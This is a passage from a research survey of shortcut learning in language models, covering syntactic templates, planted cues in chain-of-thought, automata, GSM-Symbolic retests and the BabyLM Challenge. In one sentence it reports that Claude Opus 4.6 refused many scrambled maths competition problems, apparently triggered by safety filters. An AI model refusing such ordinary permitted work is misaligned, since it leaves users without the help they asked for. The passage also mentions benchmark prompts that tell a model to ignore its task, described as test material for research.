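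*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference directly. It compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity of the sentences' internal vectors reflected their grammatical form instead. Some attention heads reliably captured the roles, so the models had extracted this information, but it had little influence on the vectors as a whole. These are older models with no training beyond word prediction, and the experiment didn't test their answers to questions.

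A model that uses syntax to work out meaning should keep its answer when a paraphrase changes only the sentence pattern, and change its answer when "lawyer" and "author" swap places. The largest OLMo model partly meets the first requirement, scoring 84% on paraphrases in the familiar domain. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that nearly everything a language model does can count as pattern matching if patterns are allowed to be abstract enough. What matters is which patterns a model uses. A sequence of word classes is more abstract than a sequence of words but still carries little information about meaning.

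### More varied patterns as a remedy

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence patterns within each domain of the training data. Adam Zewe reports in MIT News that they did not explore remedies in this work but plan to study adding more varied templates.

Using more templates within each subject may not break the link between template and subject. If geography questions use ten templates and cooking questions use ten others, each template still identifies its subject perfectly. The two subjects would have to share templates. Qin and colleagues found a similar problem with small grammars, where more varied examples sometimes made models follow the linear rule more consistently.

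An experiment on a related failure supports the idea of sharing patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to correct these, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. Removing some of the false-premise questions before retraining, or adding true-premise questions of the same form with normal answers, made this error less frequent. All versions still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

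Murray and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Their search program also found misplaced behaviour in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Because the program looks for failures, its results do not show how common failures are in ordinary use, and the researchers could not trace the causes without the training data. Many of the cues also involved vocabulary or formatting rather than sequences of word classes.

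*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reports the closest test of varied templates. They fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets, using either one or several prompt templates per dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. Training with several templates, but only one in each batch, raised the score for the worst test template from 0.21 to 0.36 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.31 to 0.45 for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst score. The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance under every method.

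Part of the difficulty is that different phrasings of the same example pull the model's weights in different directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik found such conflicts in 57% to 64% of the weights. Sadrieh (2026) adds in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that a template is rarely the best or worst for every example. Training on many templates raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much performance on a given example varied with the phrasing. A method that resolves conflicts between weight updates nearly halved this variation in models whose weights were all trained.

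Neither study measured whether the templates differed in their parts of speech, or whether models linked them to subjects. A direct test would repeat the OLMo experiment with three training sets: one template per relation, several templates per relation with none shared between relations, and several templates that all relations share. The last set would also need wording that makes the relation clear, since the template could no longer indicate it.

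Developers may also struggle to get more varied sentence patterns from model-written training data. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had open models rewrite Wikipedia articles, news and simple explanations from an online forum. On most measures of syntax, the models' versions varied less than the originals and contained fewer extreme cases, such as unusually complex sentences.

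## Step-by-step procedures beyond the training length

Some tasks, such as adding a column of figures, have an exact procedure that a person would carry out one step at a time. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use one layer per step in a single pass once the input is long enough. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies what it can compute instead.

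They used automata, simple machines that read a string of T symbols one at a time. At every moment the machine is in one of finitely many states, and a fixed table δ gives the next state q from the previous one and the current symbol σ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way to compute all these states exactly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. They also limit the network's width, since a wide enough network could store the answer to every input. Such a shortcut can be right on every string, whereas Geirhos and colleagues use the word for rules that fail under harder tests.

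### How many layers are enough

| Automaton | Layers sufficient for strings of length T |
|---|---|
| Any automaton with finitely many states | a number proportional to log T |
| Solvable automaton with N states | a number that depends on N but not on T |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2, if the network can take maxima |
| Non-solvable automaton | no fixed number, unless two classes of circuits called TC⁰ and NC¹ coincide |

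The logarithm comes from combining symbols in pairs. Each symbol acts as a function that turns one state into another, and applying two of these functions in a row is itself a function. Eight symbols become four functions, then two, then one, so they take three rounds, while a thousand symbols take ten.

Solvable automata break down into memory cells that an input can overwrite and counters that return to zero at a limit. A single Transformer layer can handle either kind of component. Tracking five objects as they change places requires a non-solvable automaton. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as theorists generally believe, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can do this for strings of every length.

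These theorems establish what a Transformer can represent, not what it learns. The limit on non-solvable automata applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its steps makes a new pass for every token, so it can carry out long calculations despite this limit.

### Parity by counting

A sequential procedure can check whether a string of zeros and ones, of any length, has an even number of ones. It keeps one bit, which starts at 0 for "even" and flips at every 1. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the bit takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 1 in turn. It ends at 1, so the number of ones is odd.

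A one-layer Transformer can count instead. An attention head that gives every position equal weight computes the average of the symbols, here 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives the count c, which is 3. The small network after the attention step must then turn the count into "even" or "odd". If all the training strings have four symbols, this function is enough, where [x]₊ stands for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise:

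f(c) = c − 2[c − 1]₊ + 2[c − 2]₊ − 2[c − 3]₊

The network answers "odd" if f(c) is above ½.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Network's answer | even | odd | even | odd | even | even | even | even | even |
| Right answer | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |

The network is right on all sixteen strings of length four. On strings of length eight, it errs whenever there are five or seven ones. That happens in 64 of the 256 strings, so it scores 75%. At length sixteen it scores 51%, barely better than guessing. The training strings are consistent with both flipping a bit and looking up a count, just as McCoy, Frank and Linzen's questions were ambiguous between two auxiliaries.

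### New counts and longer strings

Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the non-solvable ones, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source. More complex automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they continued.

In the training strings for parity, zeros and ones were equally likely. A string of 100 symbols therefore usually had about 50 ones, and only about four strings in 100,000 had 70 or more. When the researchers made ones more or less frequent, accuracy fell, and the errors occurred at counts that had been rare in training. A network that counts the ones would be expected to fail in this way. An LSTM, which updates its state symbol by symbol, stayed at 100% accuracy.

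The Transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, for parity and for matching nested brackets. One possible cause is that longer strings contain position numbers the network has never seen. Shifting the positions at random during training, so that the network sees them all, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Removing the position information did not make it perfect either. Unfamiliar positions are therefore only part of the problem, as they were for deeper nesting in semantic parsing.

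Accuracy stayed at 100% on longer strings when the model both wrote down each state as it went along and used attention that favoured recent tokens. Each step then required only the last state and the next symbol. This method is slower, because the model has to take T steps in sequence instead of processing the whole string at once.

### Planted cues in written reasoning

Written steps can contain misleading cues of their own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

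One experiment compared two ways of writing out a multi-step arithmetic calculation. A chain-of-thought model writes every step in one long text, called a trace, and keeps all of it in context. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. When it adds 6 and 1, for example, its context contains the 6 but not the steps that produced it. Both models were six-layer Transformers with roughly 10 million parameters, trained on the same expressions.

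Both models were trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and were nearly perfect on new expressions in that range. On traces up to a quarter longer, the chain-of-thought model scored 79.0% and the recursive model 99.3%. On traces one and a half to two times as long, the chain-of-thought model scored 14.2%, compared with 10% for guessing a digit, and the recursive model scored 99.6%.

This comparison favours the recursive model. Both models learn a separate vector for each position in their context. Longer traces take the chain-of-thought model to positions whose vectors were never trained, while the recursive model's position numbering restarts with each subproblem. The untrained vectors alone could explain much of the chain-of-thought model's drop.

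The experiments with planted cues largely avoid this difficulty, since in most of them the training and test expressions contain the same kinds of subproblems. Yang and colleagues built six sets of expressions in which some feature of the trace always agreed with the answer during training. In one of them, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long subexpression with the value z. They chose Y as follows:

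Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10

In training, Y is chosen so that adding it to the last digit of z⁴ always gives z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 1 + 2 = 3. A model can therefore get the right answer either by doing the addition or by copying z from earlier in the trace. In the test, Y is random. If z is 3 and Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The recursive model cannot copy z because it receives only the last digit of z⁴, which is 1 whether z is 1, 3, 7 or 9.

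The table gives the results on 300 test expressions per set, after the cue stopped agreeing with the answer.

| Cue that agreed with the answer in training | Recursive | Chain of thought | Gap in points | Chain-of-thought answers that match the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 80.3 | 92.7% |
| A number inside a helper step whose result is discarded | 86.0% | 0.3% | 85.7 | 99.3% |
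| Sum of the first three results inside a subexpression | 95.7% | 10.3% | 85.3 | 88.0% |
| Sum of the last three results inside a subexpression | 99.7% | 1.0% | 98.7 | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions at which a step returned zero | 97.0% | 14.7% | 82.3 | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer is at an even or odd position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.0 | 90.3% |

Only the last digit of each sum counts. On expressions where the cue still worked, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% in every set. Its later errors were not random, because a model that guessed digits would match the cue only about 10% of the time. In the last row, only two answers are possible and the cue always gives the wrong one, so the match rate gives no information beyond the accuracy. Even so, the accuracy of 9.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

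The recursive model succeeded partly because the researchers hid the cue from it. The more informative finding is that the chain-of-thought model almost always learned the cue when it could have learned the calculation. But the cue predicted the answer perfectly in training, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether a few counterexamples would have stopped the model from relying on it, or whether large pretrained models behave the same way.

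### Why hiding context helps

Yang and colleagues explain the result by the length of the rules involved. Suppose a learner always picks the shortest rule that fits its n training examples, and that this rule takes L bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is (693 + 3) / 100,000, or 0.7%. A chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with a rule longer by at most a roughly constant factor. If that factor is two, the limit rises to 1.4%, so giving a model more information than it needs does little harm on familiar data.

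The formula applies equally to a shortcut that fits the training data, and copying a number can take fewer bits than calculating it. Suppose the learner finds a rule about the whole trace that is shorter than any rule about the subproblem alone. Yang and colleagues prove that this rule must get some subproblem from the training data wrong when the subproblem appears by itself. A recursive model gives the same answer wherever a subproblem occurs, because the subproblem is its only input. Here a preference for simplicity favours the shortcut, whereas in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments it favoured the structural rule.

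Hiding context works only when a task divides into self-contained parts, and it does not help with unfamiliar subproblems. On traces more than five times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%. Excluding expressions with a single context longer than any in training raised this to 85.0%.

Related evidence comes from much larger models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All the open-weight models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse when other problems came first, while the proprietary models were less affected. In the open models they examined, the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. These results support isolating subproblems,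 but they are evidence of distraction rather than a shortcut, because the earlier problems contained no cue to the answer.

### Images and the link between colour and shape

Changing the form of the training data can also remove a shortcut. In *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026), a small Transformer read descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", followed by a list that assigned an item to each shape. When asked which item went with "red", it had to find the red shape and then that shape's item. After training on text with up to eight objects, it had perfect accuracy within that range but averaged 37.2% with more objects.

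The researchers then replaced the descriptions with pictures of the shapes, and later trained the model on a mixture of pictures and text. No training example had more than eight objects. The table gives the model's accuracy on text describing more than eight.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens inserted | 57.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then both | 69.5% |
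| Pictures and meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

To explain the gain, Buzeta and colleagues looked at binding, the way a model links a colour to its shape. A model can bind by position, pairing the second colour with the second shape, or by content, looking up which shape goes with "red". They used activation patching with inputs altered so that the two strategies would give different answers. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. The model trained on pictures relied mainly on content, and continued to do so when text was reintroduced. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so token order does not indicate which colour belongs to which shape.

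Pictures also take up many more tokens than words, which exposes the model to more positions. The meaningless tokens used to test this explanation produced 20 of the 32 points that pictures gained. Much of the improvement could therefore come from new positions, although adding pictures to the meaningless tokens gained another 26 points. The strategy also varied with the random seed and the program that encoded the pictures.

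Large models show a similar difference. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images, scored 76.0%, compared with 62.6% for the language model it is based on. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small experiment is better evidence that pictures cause the change.

### Grade-school problems with new names and numbers

In 2024, the best-known evidence of shortcuts in mathematics came from school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates, produced 50 variants of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.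 The researchers suggested that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

Even then, GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to the gap between a model's best and worst scores on sets of 100 variants, which exceeded 12 points for one Google model. But a model with an 85% chance of solving each problem would show a gap of about 16 points across 50 such sets by luck alone.

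Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in performance between the original problems and the variants. The variants also had larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the 2024 study reported. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight, which suggests that some of the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the reasoning. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns memorised in training. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance, so the result does not show that the other twelve models were unaffected.

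*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) retested the irrelevant clauses by comparing them with filler that contained the same numbers but suggested no calculation. When models wrote out their steps, the filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the irrelevant clauses did. Filler without digits had no detectable effect. An extra number therefore does some harm by itself, and wording that suggests using it in a calculation roughly doubles the loss.

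### Which failures remain

Frontier models now solve research-level mathematics problems, which rules out the general claim that language models cannot reason logically. Some narrower claims have held up better.

Stronger models are mostly no longer sensitive to wording in school arithmetic. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems in seven ways and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small Phi-4 mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format well. Gemini also handled irrelevant context, which still caused GPT-4o mini to fail.

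All four models did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer without pointing this out. This is the clearest remaining sign of a familiar procedure applied where it does not fit, although none of the four is a current frontier model. Each model also fell below 80% of its normal accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the task. That result reflects which instruction a model follows more than how well it does arithmetic.

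Golikov and colleagues tested models on harder problems. They scrambled the text of questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways and told the models how to unscramble it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, and the researchers suspect its safety filters caused the refusals.

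Unscrambling the text is a separate task from solving the problems, so these losses do not show that the open models would fail on ordinary variants. On one set of questions, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns, although the mathematics was the same. Answers that exceeded the token limit also counted as wrong.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition built on olympiad problems, is the closest counterpart to GSM-Symbolic for frontier models. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template, with a program that computes the answer for new values. In one template, the side lengths of a triangle can change while the reasoning stays the same. Štefánik and colleagues report that such variants can systematically mislead frontier models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro. A model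 that solves a hard problem may therefore fail on its variants. The organisers designed the variants to expose weaknesses, so the finding does not indicate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Entrants in the competition use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will still answer correctly when a problem it got right is changed. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal vectors predicted this correctly 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

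## The BabyLM Challenge: training on 100 million words or fewer

Children in the United States hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. BERT was trained on about 3 billion words and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. In 2023 a group of linguists and computer scientists started the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, which received 162 models from 31 teams.

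The organisers set the limit to encourage developers to look for designs that learn a rule from few examples. Developers have little incentive to do this when they can always add more text. The limit also makes the models affordable for a university to train.

They also wanted to test the general form of Chomsky's argument about questions, known as the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that children's input is too sparse to single out the right grammar, so children must have language-specific biases. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, explain how a language model could provide evidence against this argument. If a learner without such biases acquires the right generalisation from the same amount of input, then the input was sufficient. The result would not show that children learn in the same way. It would also be weak evidence if the model had advantages that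 children lack, such as thousands of times more sentences, or training text that includes linguistics textbooks that spell out the critical examples. A model's failure would be weak evidence for the argument, because a different design might succeed on the same data.

### The budget and the corpus

Warstadt and colleagues started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years this comes to 24 to 84 million, which they rounded up to 100 million. Models in the Strict track may train on 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track on 10 million, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. The 2023 edition also had a Loose track, which allowed images, music and other non-linguistic data in addition to 100 million words.

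The organisers supply a corpus for each word limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the composition of a later version, which contains far more child-directed speech and children's literature.

| Source | Words in 2023 | Words in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 million | 20 million |
| CHILDES transcripts | 4.2 million | 29 million |
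| Conversations between adults | 9.3 million | 9 million |
| Children's books and stories | 8.8 million | 26 million |
| Other books | 9.5 million | none |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 million | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 million | 15 million |
| Standard English Wikipedia | 10.1 million | none |

By 2025, teams could also assemble their own corpus within the word limit.

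At first, the rules limited the size of the training corpus but not the number of passes a model could make through it. The 2023 winner made over 450 passes through the large corpus and over 2,000 through the small one, which comes to at least 44 billion and 20 billion words. Even the model trained on the small corpus therefore processed several times as many words as BERT's training set contains. Since 2025, models in the Strict-Small track may process at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats, and those in the other tracks at most a billion, which is ten passes through a full-sized corpus. Charpentier and colleagues give two reasons for the cap. Children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but not hundreds of times, and in 2024 models trained for more passes had scored higher, which favoured teams with more computing power.

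### What the winners changed

The 2023 winner in both text-only tracks was ELC-BERT, which Charpentier and Samuel (2023) describe in *Not all layers are equally as important*. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer receives the sum of the outputs of all the layers before it, with equal weight. ELC-BERT learns the weights instead:

inputₙ = Σᵢ αᵢₙ · outputᵢ, where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and the weights αᵢₙ add up to 1

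Layer 0 is the list of word vectors that enters the network. The third layer might take 20% of its input from layer 0, 10% from layer 1 and 70% from layer 2. In one version of the trained network, the first five layers drew heavily on the original word vectors, while layers 6 to 10 relied mostly on the three layers just before them. Charpentier and Samuel suggest that the early layers process surface information and the middle ones process more abstract linguistic features. The weights show where a layer's input comes from but not what the layer computes from it.

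This change probably does not explain ELC-BERT's win. The earlier model it builds on, LTG-BERT, scored 85.8% on BLiMP's minimal pairs after training on 100 million words, compared with 85.3% for ELC-BERT. LTG-BERT combined four modifications of the Transformer. The easiest to interpret is disentangled attention, which represents a word's content separately from its position. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this could make it easier to learn abstract roles such as "subject", but nobody had tested the modification on its own. When they retrained both models for only 20 passes, the scores fell slightly, to the level of other leading entries, so long training accounts for at least part of the win.

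GPT-BERT won the 2024 challenge by combining the two usual training objectives, masked and causal language modelling, in one network. A masked model normally predicts a hidden word from its output at that word's position, whereas a causal model predicts each word from its output at the position before. GPT-BERT uses the position before for both objectives, so that the same network can alternate between them.

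The balance between masked and causal prediction had little effect on GPT-BERT's scores. Charpentier and colleagues retrained the model for the 2025 edition with different mixtures of the two. The best of the versions trained mainly on masked prediction averaged 63.0 on the challenge's language tasks, an even mixture reached 62.7, and a version trained almost entirely on causal prediction reached 62.0. GPT-2, which uses only causal prediction, scored 55.4. Most of GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 must therefore come from other differences in architecture and training settings.

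The 2025 edition gave separate awards for language tasks and for human-likeness, which includes how well a model predicts reading times and the order in which children learn words. Both winners for language tasks changed which words the model has to fill in:

- Simple Diffusion, in the 100-million-word track, trains by restoring text with varying amounts hidden, and hides rare words more often than common ones.
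- AMLM-Hard-Decay, in the 10-million-word track, hides the words that the model currently finds hardest to predict.

The human-likeness awards went to CLASS-IT, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and to MoEP, which divides its computation among specialised modules. In a new track for interactive learning, the winning model wrote story endings, and a larger model scored them.

Progress in 2025 was modest. Simple Diffusion averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best retrained GPT-BERT, included only as a baseline, averaged 63.0. CLASS-IT also scored lower on human-likeness than a GPT-BERT baseline (20.4 against 26.5). In the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay beat the best baseline by one point.

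### The 2026 and Chinese editions

The fourth edition was part of a workshop at the EMNLP 2026 conference. According to the BabyLM website, it kept the limit of ten passes, removed toxic text from the corpora and added a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams could also use images or feedback from a larger model in the two text tracks.

The available scores are interim standings. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, below the winning scores of 2023 and 2024. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports first place in the multilingual track at the time of submission, 11 points above its baseline. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarise the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, and they split the text into single characters instead of word pieces. The result is useful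 for training models in languages with little text, but it is less informative about learning from limited input, because the model that rewrote the corpus was trained on a vast amount of text.

A separate Chinese competition, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), drew 18 teams and allowed 102 million words of training data with any number of passes. The winner, BabyDragon-v4, learned to predict both hidden words and the pronunciation of Chinese characters. Its creators also added 6.76 million words of text generated by rules, mostly facts about how characters sound and which parts they contain. The model learned something like a general rule for which characters sound the same, since it generalised well to pairs that these facts had not covered. Its knowledge of how characters are built seemed mostly memorised, because it depended much more on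 whether the facts had included the character.

The best entry scored 61.0 on Chinese grammar and comprehension. A standard Chinese BERT trained on a much larger corpus scored 66.0, so the word limit still lowered performance.

### Putting the sentences in order

Curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy material before hard material, was the most popular approach in both 2023 and 2025. Adults tend to do something similar with small children by using short, simple sentences. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small recurrent network learned English embedded clauses only if it started with simple sentences or a limited memory. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no such benefit in 1999, and in their experiments withholding complex sentences at the start could slow learning.

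Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried a curriculum. They ordered sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or probability under another model, or they let the vocabulary grow during training. Most found no consistent improvement. The most thorough attempt, CLIMB, varied the vocabulary, the measure of difficulty and the training objective, but none of its curricula improved scores across the tests.

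The BabyLM curricula may have failed because easy sentences tend to fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues' small Transformers learned the hierarchical rule for questions only with the help of centre-embedded sentences, which an easy-to-hard curriculum introduces late. However, nobody has shown that this caused the failures.

Some orderings have worked. The best entry for Chinese grammar and comprehension trained on sequences of up to 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and finally on the full-length corpus. This raised its average from 59.7 to 61.0, with the largest gain in reading comprehension. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) concludes that curricula based on the model's own predictions affect learning substantially, whereas those that people design in advance do not help consistently. AMLM-Hard-Decay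 in effect uses the first kind of curriculum when it selects which words to hide, though a child has no obvious equivalent.

Most of the larger gains came from changes to the architecture or the training objective. Preparing the text carefully also helped, for example by splitting long passages into single sentences. This ranking comes from comparing whole entries, which usually differed in several ways at once. In 2023, the entries with the best architecture had also trained for by far the longest. In 2025, when the challenge capped training exposure, new architectures and objectives again did best, and scores in the two text tracks were not strongly related to the amount of computation.

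### A surface feature against a syntactic one

None of the scores above shows whether a model relies on shortcuts. A model can raise its score on MNLI, one of the language tasks, by judging from the words two sentences share, and it can get some BLiMP pairs right by favouring familiar word sequences.

In 2023 the challenge also included the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which tests this directly. It applies the method of ambiguous data to a pretrained model. Researchers fine-tune the model to sort sentences into two classes, and in all the training sentences a surface feature and a linguistic feature give the same answer. In the test sentences, the two features conflict. Warstadt and colleagues give this example:

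| Use | Sentence | Contains "the" | Contains an adjective | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The big dog barked | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | A dog barked | no | no | 0 |
| Test | A big dog barked | no | yes | 1 if the model uses the adjective |
| Test | The dog barked | yes | no | 1 if the model uses "the" |

Other linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Another surface feature is whether "the" comes before "a".

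The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic feature would give. It ranges from −1, when the model always follows the surface feature, to 1, when it always follows the linguistic one. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the model follows the linguistic feature on a share q of the items in each class. Then

score = q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1

A model that scores 0.47 follows the linguistic feature on about 74% of items, and one that scores −0.26 follows it on 37%. A model averages zero if it always follows the linguistic feature in half of the tasks and always the surface feature in the other half.

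The 2020 study that introduced the test, also led by Alex Warstadt, compared RoBERTa-type models with different amounts of pretraining. The preference for linguistic features grew with the amount of text, and the models' overall score rose above zero only after more than a billion words, over ten times the BabyLM limit. Tu and colleagues similarly found that models with more pretraining did better on HANS. A small training set therefore does not prevent shortcuts by itself, and seems to make them more likely in an ordinary Transformer. Training on less text could lead to a remedy only if it helped researchers find a design that needs less text to prefer structure.

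It is unclear whether the 2023 entries achieved this, because published scores for the same models differ. The table compares scores from the official leaderboard, from Charpentier and Samuel's own tests, and from Bazin and colleagues. OPT is one of the organisers' baselines.

| Model | Training words | Leaderboard | Charpentier and Samuel | Bazin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 0.47 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
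| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.29 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 100 million | 0.13 | −0.44 | not given |
| OPT | 10 million | 0.10 | −0.64 | not given |

In Charpentier and Samuel's tests, ELC-BERT's score at 100 million words had a standard deviation of 0.5, so part of the disagreement may be chance. But OPT's scores differ in the same direction, which suggests the averages were calculated differently. If so, zero may not mean the same thing in each column, and the sign of a score alone does not show which feature a model preferred.

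The two readings of the competition depend on that sign. Bazin and colleagues state that the large majority of the 2023 entries preferred the surface feature, including the winner of the 10-million-word track, and that the winner of the larger track had only a weak preference for the linguistic one. Wilcox and colleagues infer from the leaderboard, where nearly all the top entries had positive scores, that the models' success on BLiMP and the other tasks could come from real linguistic generalisations. The two papers contradict each other about ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words. Their general claims could still both be true, since one concerns all the entries and the other only the best.

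The uncertainty extends to the best-known result of the 2023 competition, that ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, outperformed Llama 2. The overall score gave a weight of 50% to BLiMP and its supplement, 30% to the fine-tuned language tasks and 20% to MSGS. ELC-BERT scored 0.74 and Llama 2 scored 0.71. Without MSGS, which had the least certain scores, and with the other weights rescaled, ELC-BERT would have scored about 0.81 and Llama 2 about 0.82. Llama 2 also had to do the language tasks from a few examples in its prompt, while the small models were fine-tuned for them. Still, ELC-BERT came close to a model trained on 20,000 times as much text.

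A low MSGS score would not have shown that a model lacks syntax, either. A model might represent adjectives well and still rely on the word "the" because it is an easier cue. People had not taken the test when Wilcox and colleagues' article appeared, so it is also unknown whether they would reliably choose the linguistic feature.

The organisers dropped MSGS after 2023. The 2026 tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) include BLiMP, MNLI, reading times and questions about the contents of boxes, but no test that sets a surface cue against a syntactic one. The competition therefore never tested whether GPT-BERT and the later winners favour surface or syntactic cues.

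### How close the models are to people

Bazin and colleagues used BLiMP to compare the best models from the challenge and related work. Accuracy rose with the amount of text, but much of the learning took place within the first 10 million words.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Small RoBERTa models | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT | 0.80 | 0.85 |
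| GPT-BERT | 0.81 | 0.86 |

GPT-BERT's score is given as 0.81 in the text but 0.71 in the results table. If 0.71 is correct, the best score with 10 million words is ELC-BERT's 0.80, which is almost the same as 0.81. The 2025 winners, whose exposure to training data was capped, reached only 0.71 with 10 million words and 0.77 with 100 million.

Wilcox and colleagues describe the best model of 2023 as just a few percentage points short of human performance. They compare it with individual people, who agree with BLiMP's labels nearly 90% of the time. The gap is about ten points when the model is compared with people's pooled judgements, the usual baseline. Individual agreement is a reasonable standard for judging whether a model does as well as one speaker, but it is less suitable for judging whether a model has learned the grammar, because some of a person's errors come from inattention. The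 organisers also removed test items with words that were rare or absent in the small corpus, so the models and the people judged slightly different sets of sentences.

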